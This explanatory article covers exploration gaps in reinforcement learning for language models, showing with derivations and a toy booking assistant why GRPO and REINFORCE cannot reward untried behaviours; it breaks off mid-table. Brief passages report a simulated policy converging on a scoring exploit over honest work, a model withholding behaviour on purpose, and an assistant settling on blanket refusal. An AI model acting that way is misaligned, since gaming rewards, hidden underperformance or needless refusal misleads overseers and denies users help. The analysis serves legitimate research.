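# Exploration gaps in reinforcement learning: behaviours a policy never tries and so never learns

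## What is an exploration gap?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the result, and a training algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. An exploration gap is a behaviour that would score well but that the system never tries. The algorithm can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, so the system doesn't learn it, however large the reward. Researchers have studied the problem a good deal since 2025 because reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

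### The basic vocabulary

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training it means changing the network's numerical parameters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the policy is the language model itself. Appending a token to a text involves no chance, so all the randomness in a written answer comes from the model's choice of tokens. Nothing outside the model will produce a behaviour that its probabilities leave out.

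An attempt, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode, is one try at a task, from the prompt to the end of the answer. A behaviour is a set of attempts that share some feature, such as asking a question before answering. Any one wording of a question may be very unlikely, but the probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that would count.

The reward is the number that the scoring procedure assigns to an attempt. It may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, from tests run on code, or from a second model that stands in for human judgement. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward also scores the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards dominate in practice. Yang and colleagues describe the typical case, in which every intermediate step receives zero and the only score comes at the end.

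Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and then usually to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The starting model is the policy when reinforcement learning begins. Papers often call it the base model, even if it has already been fine-tuned. People supply the text the model learns from in both earlier stages, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material, which is why a behaviour can be missing from it.

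### The training loop

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of the training loop for agents that operate everyday software by writing code. The current policy makes several attempts at each task in a batch, and a set of tests scores every attempt. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than a baseline. It then updates the parameters once, making attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy makes the attempts for the next batch.

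The baseline comes from the group, that is, from the other attempts at the same task. This is the central device of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind most of the work discussed here. If attempt *i* in a group of *n* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division. With or without it, a group in which all eight attempts earn the same reward has no differences to work with. Every advantage is then zero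 (implementations add a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero), and the group's rewards push the policy in no direction.

Each batch comes from the policy produced by the last update, so the effects of updates compound. A behaviour that appears a few times and earns high reward will appear more often in the next batch, which gives it more chances to be rewarded again. This process can't reinforce a behaviour that doesn't appear at all.

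### An assistant that never asks

A small invented case makes this concrete. A user writes "Book us a table for Friday" and gives no restaurant, time or number of guests. The assistant can do one of three things:

| Behaviour | Probability under the starting model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the missing details | 0.90 | 0 |
| Refuse the request | 0.0999 | 0 |
| Ask for the missing detail | 0.0001 | 1 |

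On average, 1,000 attempts contain about 900 guesses, 100 refusals and 0.1 questions. The chance that they contain no questions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. With groups of eight, about one group in 1,250 includes a question. Raising the reward for asking from 1 to 100 changes none of these figures, because the reward is given only after the attempts are sampled.

Real assistants are usually less extreme. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on dialogues in which it had to work out what a speaker was referring to, which was sometimes ambiguous. By default, the model asked no question in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous episodes, but asked one in 51.9 per cent of the episodes that needed none. Its accuracy (0.782) was no better than that of a policy that always answered at once (0.792), and its questions only reduced its reward. The model judged badly when to ask, but this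 is not yet an exploration gap, because it did ask in about a quarter of the ambiguous episodes, and training can build on those. The figure of 0.0001 in the table describes a model that lacks even these episodes to build on.

### Three conditions

An exploration gap exists when three conditions hold: the behaviour would be rewarded if it occurred; the policy could represent it, meaning that the same network with other parameter values would produce it; and the attempts sampled in training do not contain it. The assistant in the table meets the first condition by construction. It presumably meets the second, since asking for a time and a number of guests takes no skill beyond those it uses to write a guess. Whether it meets the third depends on how many attempts the developer can run, because a behaviour with a probability of 0.0001 will probably appear in a large enough sample, whereas one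 with a probability of exactly zero never will.

The third condition is a matter of degree. Training can miss a behaviour that appears only rarely, and complete absence is the limiting case. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which, for example, an agent faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The key usually works, but for the kind of chest at issue here, the hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. The researchers varied how often the training games showed the switch to the hammer. When it appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it, although at the upper end of that range most runs did when given four to eight times the training budget.

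Whether there is an exploration gap also depends on how broadly we define the behaviour. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so there rose by 93 percentage points. Switching tools had worked on other obstacles, and from those it had learned a general habit of switching after repeated failure. This looks like a gap that closed by itself if we treat switching on that one obstacle as a separate behaviour, but there was no gap if we count the general habit, which was in the samples all along.

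None of the conditions depends on what a model wants or intends, though a model that withheld a behaviour on purpose would produce the same gap in its samples. There is little reason to attribute a motive to the puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, which had about 10 million parameters in their standard form and had been trained only on games produced by a scripted player. They used the hammer about as often as that player did.

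### Four problems that look the same

A flat reward curve, or a behaviour that fails to appear after training, can have other causes, and these call for other remedies.

The network may be incapable of the behaviour. A very small model might be unable to carry out the computation under any parameter values, in which case more attempts or better examples would not help. Getting the same network to do the task by some other route rules this out. In Prakash and Buvanesh's *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on a path-finding puzzle but solved the same puzzle after a change to the training data alone, so it had the capacity from the start. Similarly, in the grid-world tasks of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models never found a safe route that was not hard to walk, and going from 1.5 to 14 billion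 parameters did not help. General guides tend to blur the distinction between incapacity and a failure to explore. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists capabilities "entirely absent" from the starting model among the things that reinforcement learning cannot introduce, and gives the example of a model that solves 0 per cent of its problems and therefore gets no signal. Such a model does get no signal, but it could be either incapable of solving the problems or capable and never happen to try the right thing.

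Sometimes the reward is at fault. If the reward in the booking example gave full marks to any confident reply, training would favour guessing even for an assistant that asked half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a run in which the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The model produced plenty of correct answers, but the reward favoured something else, so the remedy was a better reward. An exploration gap can occur even when the reward is sound, and improving the reward does not close it.

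Delayed reward is a third cause, and perhaps the easiest to mistake for an exploration gap, since long tasks often have both. When a reward arrives only after hundreds of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It arises only when some attempt has succeeded, because otherwise there is no credit to assign. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried a method that scores each intermediate step by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many succeed. On an easy version of their puzzle, which the starting model solved about 20 per cent of the time, the model learned in fewer rounds with this method than with the plain algorithm. On the hard version none of the continuations succeeded, so every step scored zero and the model learned nothing.

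Finally, the training prompts may never call for the behaviour. If every booking request in the training set names the restaurant, the time and the number of guests, asking a question earns no reward, and a policy that never asks does not have an exploration problem. The first condition fails on those prompts, even if the developer wants the model to ask questions in later use. Ordinary question sets have this weakness because their questions are complete. *When and What to Ask* (2026) therefore degrades existing mathematical and medical questions so that the model has something to ask about. Even with better prompts, a model may still not ask. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trains its model on example dialogues that contain clarifying questions before starting reinforcement learning.

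### Names in the literature

The problem has no settled name. Prakash and Buvanesh describe a "zero-reward barrier", where learning stalls because the starting model samples no correct solution. The term "exploration stagnation" comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Stepwise Hints Enhance Reinforcement Learning to Reason*, and means that a model stays within a "comfort zone" of familiar solutions. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adopted the term in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* and linked it to problems on which every attempt in the group fails. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) use "zero-hit regime" for prompts on which none of a stated number of attempts passes the check. Pu and colleagues use "signal starvation" for a shortage of groups that contain both successes and failures.

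These terms differ slightly in meaning. Signal starvation is the broadest, because it also covers groups in which every attempt succeeds. Such groups are as uninformative as those in which every attempt fails, but a mastered task is not an exploration gap. The zero-hit regime is useful because its problems can be counted. Guo and colleagues gave two models 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 mathematics problems. The model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no correct answer to 46.6 per cent of them, and the model with 8 billion produced none to 25.8 per cent. They add that such a problem may still be solvable, as a correct solution may be too improbable to appear in 32 attempts.

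Most of these names describe a problem on which nothing the model tries earns a reward. An exploration gap can also occur in a task where the model usually succeeds. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the key opens most of the chests, so the model keeps earning rewards throughout training, and its average score barely reflects how rarely it tries the hammer.

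## Why does a behaviour that is never sampled receive no credit?

The rule that turns scored attempts into parameter changes goes back to Williams (1992). *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* introduced it in a family of algorithms named REINFORCE, and GRPO and most other reinforcement learning methods for language models still have the same basic form. Its short derivation shows where an untried behaviour drops out of the calculation.

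### From average reward to an update

Let π(x) be the probability that the policy makes attempt x, and r(x) the reward for that attempt. The average reward is

J = Σₓ π(x) r(x),

where the sum runs over every possible attempt, including those the policy almost never makes. Training tries to raise J by changing the parameters. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest, and since the reward for a given attempt does not depend on the parameters, only the probabilities change:

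∇J = Σₓ r(x) ∇π(x).

Every possible attempt still has a term here. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can add the terms up. The way round this is an identity from calculus, ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇log π(x), which gives

∇J = Σₓ π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x).

This is an average over attempts in which each attempt counts in proportion to its probability, and we can estimate such an average by sampling. We draw N attempts x₁, …, x_N from the policy and compute

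∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) ∇log π(xᵢ).

The sum now has terms only for the sampled attempts, so the reward for any other attempt does not enter the calculation.

The estimate is still correct on average. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that increases J, and that it is proportional to ∇J if all parameters share a single learning rate. But this average covers all the batches the policy might have produced, including the few that contain a rare attempt, while a training run has only the batches it draws. The proof also has to handle outputs of probability zero, for which ∇log π is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Williams points out that the algorithm never needs this value because such outputs never occur.

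The full REINFORCE rule subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

change in parameters = α (r(x) − b) ∇log π(x),

where α is the learning rate. The baseline does not alter the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σₓ π(x) ∇log π(x) = Σₓ ∇π(x) = 0. For this to hold, b must not depend on the attempt it is compared with. The group mean in GRPO does include the attempt's own reward, but this changes little: the difference between rᵢ and the mean of all n rewards is (n − 1)/n times the difference between rᵢ and the mean of the others.

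The probability of a written answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so ∇log π(x) is a sum over tokens, and each token's term is multiplied by the same factor r(x) − b. If the booking assistant greets the user and then asks for a time, the greeting receives as much credit as the question. Williams gives a version of REINFORCE for such multi-step tasks and reports that it was especially slow in simulations, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

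### The expected push on a rare action

The booking example is small enough to work out the gradient in full. Suppose the assistant has one adjustable number θ(a) for each of its three behaviours and chooses between them by the softmax formula,

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_b exp θ(b).

Language models use the same formula to turn the network's scores into next-token probabilities. When the policy picks behaviour b, the derivative of log π(b) with respect to θ(a) is 1 − π(a) if b is a, and −π(a) otherwise. Putting this into the gradient gives the expected push on θ(a):

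π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

The push is therefore the probability of the behaviour multiplied by how much its reward exceeds the average reward, J. In the example, only asking earns a reward, so J = 0.0001.

| Behaviour | Probability π(a) | Advantage r(a) − J | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.90 | −0.0001 | −0.00009 |
| Refuse | 0.0999 | −0.0001 | −0.00001 |
| Ask | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | +0.0001 |

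Asking has by far the largest advantage, but its low probability cancels almost all of it. With the exact gradient and a learning rate of 1, the probability of asking would take about 2,800 updates to double from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and about 5,700 in total to reach one half.

Real training lacks even this small, steady push. A batch of eight attempts contains no question 99.92 per cent of the time (0.9999⁸). Every reward in such a batch is zero, so the estimate without a baseline is also zero. About one batch in 1,250 contains a question, and then the estimated push on θ(ask) is about 0.125, over a thousand times the expected value. The average over all batches still equals the expected value, at 0.125/1,250 = 0.0001. With a learning rate of 1, the first question would raise the probability of asking from 0.0001 to about 0.000125. The assistant would then need another 1,000 batches, on average,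 before it asked again.

A larger reward helps only in batches where the policy asks a question. Raising the reward for asking from 1 to 100 increases the expected push a hundredfold, to about 0.01, but the whole increase comes from the one batch in 1,250 that contains a question.

A common behaviour with a modest reward can make this problem worse. Suppose one guess in ten is right, so that guessing earns 0.1 on average. The average reward J rises to about 0.09, and the expected push on guessing becomes 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.0901), or about 0.009. The push on asking is still about 0.00009. Guessing therefore gets a push nearly a hundred times larger than asking does, even though its average reward is only a tenth as large. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, derives the same formula for a toy policy with three actions and describes the result as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In one of its simulations,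 honest work on a task succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a trick that exploits the scoring always succeeds. If the trick starts out rare enough, the policy learns honest work first. With exact gradients and enough further training, it still ends up using the trick, because the trick earns more.

### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

GRPO uses advantages computed within a group in place of raw rewards. Tang and colleagues write out its gradient for a single problem, leaving aside two technical parts (a limit on the size of each change, and a penalty for moving away from a reference model). What remains is

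Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ ∇log π(token t of attempt i).

Each attempt's advantage Aᵢ multiplies the term for each of its tokens. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero, and so is the whole expression. Eight scores of 0 therefore give the same update as eight scores of 1, or eight scores of −1 if the developer penalises failure.

The penalty that Tang and colleagues set aside still applies when all the advantages in a group are zero, so it can still change the parameters. Pu and colleagues, for example, keep a penalty that pulls the policy back towards the starting model. But this penalty contains no information about the reward, and the behaviour was already too rare in the starting model.

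Now suppose that exactly one of n attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 1/n. The variance is (1/n)(1 − 1/n), so the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. Dividing each attempt's distance from the mean by this number gives

- for the success: (1 − 1/n) × n/√(n − 1) = √(n − 1);
- for each failure: (−1/n) × n/√(n − 1) = −1/√(n − 1).

When one sample in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of about −0.38. For other numbers of successes, too, standardising gives more weight to the rarer result.

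| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Standardising also removes the effect of the reward's size. If success earns 100 instead of 1, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both grow a hundredfold, so the lone success still has an advantage of 2.65. In GRPO with a single success-or-failure reward, a larger reward for asking therefore has no effect, even in the rare group that contains a question.

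A lone success in a group produces a large update. If the group contains one question and seven guesses, a single update with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of asking from 0.0001 to about 0.00019, compared with 0.000125 under the plain rule. This helps when the success is the behaviour the developer wants, but does harm when it is a fluke. Pu and colleagues argue that on hard tasks a single lucky attempt dominates the group's gradient, so the signal is usually absent and is erratic when it appears. They think this plausibly explains why some developers found the hardest tasks harmful and removed them from training. They calculate that for a task the model solves 5 per cent of the time, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure 34 per cent of the time, and a group of 32 does 81 per cent of the time. At the booking assistant's rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 32 would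 contain a question only 0.32 per cent of the time.

### Finer credit assignment

Guo and colleagues point out that an outcome reward does not indicate which intermediate decision should change. Many researchers have therefore tried to score individual steps, and one might hope that these more detailed scores would reveal something useful in a failed attempt.

Researchers usually define credit for a step in terms of values. The value V(s) is the average reward the current policy earns from situation s onward. Q(s, a) is the average reward if the policy first takes action a in that situation and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If developers knew these numbers exactly, they could tell better failed attempts from worse ones, because an opening that leads to success once in 1,000 tries has a higher value than one that leads to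 success once in a million.

The developer has to estimate the value of each step from the policy's attempts. The step-scoring method that Prakash and Buvanesh tried, for example, estimates the value at a given point as the share of completions from there that succeed. When no completion succeeds, the values before and after each step are both zero, so the step's advantage is also zero.

In the booking example, suppose the developer stops each of eight attempts at five points and samples eight completions from each point, making 320 completions. If each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a question, the chance that at least one does is about 3 per cent, up from 0.08 per cent with the original eight attempts. The increase comes only from the larger number of samples, so 320 new attempts from the beginning would have done as well. They might do better, since a completion that starts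 after the assistant has already guessed a time is less likely to contain a question.

Some algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the values instead of sampling completions each time. The critic has the same problem because it learns from the rewards of the same attempts. If these are all zero, it learns to predict zero. Until then, its predictions may differ from step to step, and the policy will change in response. But these differences come from the critic's initial settings and don't indicate which step would lead to success.

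Pu and colleagues note that rewards for partial success, and some step-level scores, create differences between attempts even in a group where every attempt fails. If one attempt at a software task passes six out of ten tests and another passes three, a reward equal to the share of tests passed gives them different scores, while a reward for passing all ten does not. This helps if passing more tests leads towards the missing behaviour, but Pu and colleagues warn that an attempt can pass several tests with an approach that will never pass them all. The new information comes from the tests, and the reward is now for passing more of them rather than for solving the task. Dividing the original reward more finely among the steps would not have added that information.

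### Slow learning with exact gradients

The problems so far have come from estimating the gradient with too few samples. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved that learning can be extremely slow even with the exact gradient.

Their result concerns tasks in which the policy moves through a finite set of states and has a separate parameter for every action in every state. The gradient for these parameters has the same form as in the booking example, with an added factor for how often the policy visits the state:

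push on θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the visiting frequency and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. Li and colleagues give the learner every advantage. It knows the exact gradient, starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and is equally likely to begin in any state. No state has more than three actions. Even so, they construct a task on which the number of updates needed to get reasonably close to the best policy is at least proportional to

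|S| raised to the power 2^(c/(1 − γ)),

where |S| is the number of states and c is a constant. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The task is a chain of states. In each of the main states, the policy can stop for an immediate reward of about 0.5 or move along the chain for no immediate reward. Moving on is the right choice because one action at the far end gives a reward of nearly 1. But the other action there gives nearly −1, and at first the policy chooses between them at random, so the expected reward for reaching the end is about zero. In earlier states, moving on therefore has a lower expected return than stopping, so its advantage is negative and the exact gradient correctly lowers its probability.

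This goes on until the policy has learned what to do further along. By then, moving on has become very improbable in the earlier states, and its probability recovers slowly because the push is proportional to it. The policy can learn what to do in each main state only after it has learned the one two places closer to the end. Li and colleagues show that if the later state takes time T, the earlier one takes at least on the order of T^1.5. If we ignore the constants in the proof, a delay of 1,000 updates would become about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

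This is a different failure from an exploration gap. With the exact gradient, every action contributes to every update, so no behaviour is missing and larger groups would not help. Every action also keeps a positive probability throughout, and earlier theory guarantees that the method eventually finds the best policy. The problem is that the correct action is a bad choice for a policy that makes mistakes later. In the booking example, by contrast, asking has a positive advantage from the first update, but no attempt reveals it.

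A better update rule can speed up learning without closing the exploration gap. Li and colleagues compare their result with the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, for which the known upper limit on the number of updates does not grow with the number of states. For a softmax policy with separate parameters, the rescaling cancels the factor π(a), so the update to an action's parameter depends only on that action's advantage. With exact advantages, this would raise the booking assistant's chance of asking from 0.0001 to more than one half in ten updates, instead of about 5,700. But the developer would have to know the advantage of asking, and a set of attempts without a question provides no estimate of it.

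The theorem shows that one carefully constructed task is hard for the plain method, so it is not a forecast for language models. Li and colleagues also mention that the natural policy gradient underlies several commonly used algorithms. The theorem is useful here because it separates two problems that long tasks may well combine.

### When sampling makes a gap

Sampling can also produce a failure that exact gradients avoid. Williams discusses a simple REINFORCE rule whose long-run behaviour is known for a learner with two actions. The average update always favours the better action, but the learner still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. Williams compares this with a random walk between two cliffs, where a walker who tends to drift right can still fall off on the left.

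Training can create an exploration gap even when the learner samples both actions at first. This can happen when both actions earn a positive reward and the learning rule has no baseline. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. Each time the learner tries the weaker action, the positive reward makes that action more likely. If the learner happens to sample it often enough early in training, the better action's probability can fall so low that it stops appearing. A baseline between the two rewards prevents this in this simple case, because the weaker action's reward is then below the baseline and each try makes that action less likely.

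Geodesic shows a milder version with two equally good actions and one bad one. When the two good actions start equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equal. With sampled updates, whichever good action appears more often in the first few groups tends to become more probable than the other, and repeated runs from the same starting point end with quite different mixtures. The runs differ more when groups are small and the learning rate is high. Since both actions earn the same reward, the score would not show if one had nearly vanished.

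In some tasks an action is a number, such as the force on a joint, and the policy can learn how widely to explore. Williams analyses a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution and learns both the centre and the spread. The spread widens when an action far from the centre does better than usual, and narrows when an action close to the centre does. This policy still learns only from the actions it has drawn. In simulations without a baseline, the spread could shrink to zero before the centre had reached even a local optimum, which left the policy with no variation to learn from.

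### Limits of the claim

"No credit" does not mean "no change". In the softmax example each behaviour has its own parameter, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all its behaviours, and an update based on one attempt will usually alter the probability of others. To a first approximation, an update on a sampled attempt x changes the log-probability of an unsampled attempt y by

α A(x) ∇log π(x) · ∇log π(y).

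The last part measures how similarly the two attempts depend on the parameters. Rewarding x makes y more likely if this part is positive and less likely if it is negative. In this way, training on some obstacles could make the puzzle model more likely to switch tools on an obstacle where it had never tried to.

Geodesic illustrates the point with a model in which three patterns of reasoning each determine what the policy does on two tasks. Training on only one task increases the weight of the patterns that succeed there. This also changes behaviour on the other task, although the policy never attempts it during training. Two of the patterns do equally well on the training task but produce different behaviour on the other. Their initial weights determine which one comes to dominate, so runs that look identical in training can lead to good or bad behaviour on the other task.

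The update depends on the sampled attempts and their rewards, so changing the reward for an unsampled attempt from 1 to 100, or to −100, would leave the update the same. Shared parameters may still make the missing behaviour more or less likely, but its reward doesn't affect the direction of that change. Nor does its reward affect terms such as an entropy bonus, which favours a more even spread of probability regardless of reward.

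The claim also applies only to methods that search by sampling from the policy. Williams states this assumption and mentions alternatives, including systematic search and always choosing the action that looks best, provided that the estimates of each action's value start too high and become more realistic with experience. Researchers call the second approach optimistic initial values. It is a value-based method, which means it uses these estimates to choose actions.

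Suppose the booking assistant's estimate for each behaviour starts at 5, although no reward exceeds 1. After each attempt, the estimate for the behaviour it tried moves one tenth of the way towards the reward received. The assistant guesses first and earns 0, which lowers the estimate for guessing to 4.5. The estimates for refusing and asking are still 5, so it tries refusing next, and that estimate also falls to 4.5. Asking now has the highest estimate, so on the third attempt the assistant asks a question. The estimate for asking drops too, to 4.6, but over further attempts it settles near 1 while the other two fall below it. The initial probability of 0.0001 has no effect, because the method chooses asking on the grounds that it has not yet tried it.

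This works because the assistant has a list of three behaviours, each with its own estimate. A language model has no such list and cannot try each of 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers once, so its estimates would have to treat similar answers alike. The method would need to recognise that all the wordings of a clarifying question are one untried behaviour, while thousands of rephrased guesses are not new behaviours. Otherwise, an optimistic learner could use all its attempts on new ways of guessing.

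## Why does penalising failure not create the missing behaviour?

A developer can't reward a question that the booking assistant never asks. The developer could punish its many wrong guesses, in the hope that it will eventually try something else. It often does, but it usually switches to something it was already fairly likely to do.

### Moving the zero point

Suppose the developer scores failure −1 and success 0, instead of 0 and 1. Every reward falls by 1, and so does the average reward J. The expected push on a behaviour, π(a)(r(a) − J), stays the same because rewards affect it only through the difference r(a) − J. Adding any constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the baseline, which doesn't affect the average update. This holds when each attempt is scored once. A penalty applied at every step adds up to more for longer attempts, so it can change which attempts score best.

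GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, which also removes the shift from each individual update. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are therefore still zero. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on wrong answers alone, each scored −1. They had to switch off the normalisation in their training software because it would have turned every score into zero.

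### One penalised guess

Without a baseline or normalisation, a penalty does change the policy. Suppose the booking assistant guesses once, with probability 0.9, and receives −1, and the learning rate is 1. The parameter for guessing falls by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the parameter for each other behaviour rises by that behaviour's probability.

| Behaviour | Change in θ | Probability before | Probability after |
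|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | −0.1 | 90% | 88.05% |
| Refuse | +0.0999 | 9.99% | 11.94% |
| Ask | +0.0001 | 0.0100% | 0.0108% |

The probability of guessing falls by 1.95 percentage points, and nearly all of that goes to refusing. The probability of asking rises by 0.0008 points, about 1/2,400 of the drop in guessing. A harsher penalty has much the same effect. With a penalty of −10, a single guess raises the probability of refusing to 45 per cent and that of asking to only 0.017 per cent.

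Each penalised failure raises θ(ask) slightly, even if the assistant never asks. If the probabilities stayed roughly constant, 9,999 failures would each add 0.0001, for a total of 0.9999. As in the constant-shift result, the total would be the same under the original rewards, but it would come all at once, from the one question that 10,000 attempts contain on average.

Each failed guess slightly raises the probability of asking a question, but it gives the same increase to any other behaviour with a probability of 0.0001, such as replying in Latin. About once in 10,000 attempts, the assistant replies in Latin and receives −1, which wipes out everything that behaviour had gained. When it asks a question, it receives 0, and asking keeps its gains. So the assistant still has to sample both behaviours before training can distinguish the useful one from the useless one. A behaviour with a probability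 of exactly zero gets no increase from failed guesses.

Penalties also have the least effect on a policy that makes the mistake almost every time. The parameter for guessing fell by only 0.1 because the assistant was already guessing 90 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it would have fallen by 0.001. Zhu and colleagues see this as useful in language models, because a wrong answer still contains a lot of correct grammar, and the penalty barely changes tokens that already have a probability near 1. But it is a problem when the developer wants to change one of those high-probability choices.

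### Penalising an unlikely behaviour

A penalty can also make the missing behaviour rarer. Suppose the assistant refuses, and the developer penalises that as well. The parameter for refusing falls by 0.9001, while those for guessing and asking rise by 0.9 and 0.0001. Refusing drops to 1.8 per cent, guessing rises to 98.2 per cent, and asking falls from 0.0100 to 0.0044 per cent. Asking becomes rarer because its parameter rises far less than the one for guessing.

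*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when a policy concentrates its probability on a few options, penalising an unlikely one can lower the probability of every other option except the most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect, and it is stronger when the penalised option is less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the finding to Ren and Sutherland (2025) and notes that even a simple logistic regression model with several classes behaves this way. The softmax formula is therefore enough to produce squeezing, without a large neural network.

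In the booking example, the penalties on guessing and refusing nearly cancel. The assistant guesses about nine times as often as it refuses, but each penalised refusal raises the parameter for guessing by nine times as much as each penalised guess lowers it. The average change in that parameter is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.0999 × 0.9, or −0.00009, the same as under the original rewards. If everything the assistant usually does earns the same penalty, probability moves back and forth among those behaviours, and the probability of asking grows no faster on average than before.

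In a language model, this happens at every token. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the push on an alternative token is proportional to its own probability, so valid but unlikely continuations get almost none. *SPS* (2026) describes the same process, in which the probability taken from unlikely tokens goes mainly to those that already dominate.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for this concentration in training by tracking the average log-probability of the most likely next token, the second most likely and so on in two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Under GRPO, the models increasingly sampled the top-ranked token. Training only on correct answers strengthened this trend, and training only on wrong answers slowed it without stopping it. This fits the mixed effects in the booking example, since penalising the most likely token can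 flatten the distribution, while penalising a less likely one sharpens it. Peng and colleagues therefore propose an extra-heavy penalty only when the sampled token was the top-ranked one. This helps to preserve alternatives that are already plausible, but a very unlikely token still gets only a small push, because the push is proportional to its probability.

### Unequal penalties

Developers often punish some failures more than others. Suppose a wrong guess scores −1, because it creates a booking that someone has to cancel, while refusing scores 0 and asking still scores 1. The average reward is then about −0.9, and the expected push is −0.0901 on guessing, +0.0899 on refusing and +0.00019 on asking. Asking has the highest reward, but the push on refusing is more than 450 times larger than the push on asking.

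With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the assistant refuses 99 per cent of the time after about 60 updates. By then, the probability of asking has fallen to about 0.003 per cent, a third of its initial value. The average reward has risen from −0.9 to about −0.01, so the training curve shows a large improvement. The assistant has stopped making wrong bookings by settling on refusal, the least punished behaviour it already had.

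Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, observed this outcome in a game called MysteryPath, where an agent has to reach a visible goal by following an invisible path across a grid. If the agent steps off the path, it returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, so the agent can find it by trial and error if it remembers where it stepped off. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps. In the basic version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. The penalised version also subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path.

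They trained six network designs for 20 million steps, with ten runs each. All but one had some form of memory. Some runs also used one of two novelty bonuses, E3B or NovelD, which give the agent extra reward for observations that are new to it. The table shows the share of test episodes late in training in which the agent reached the goal.

| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
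|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

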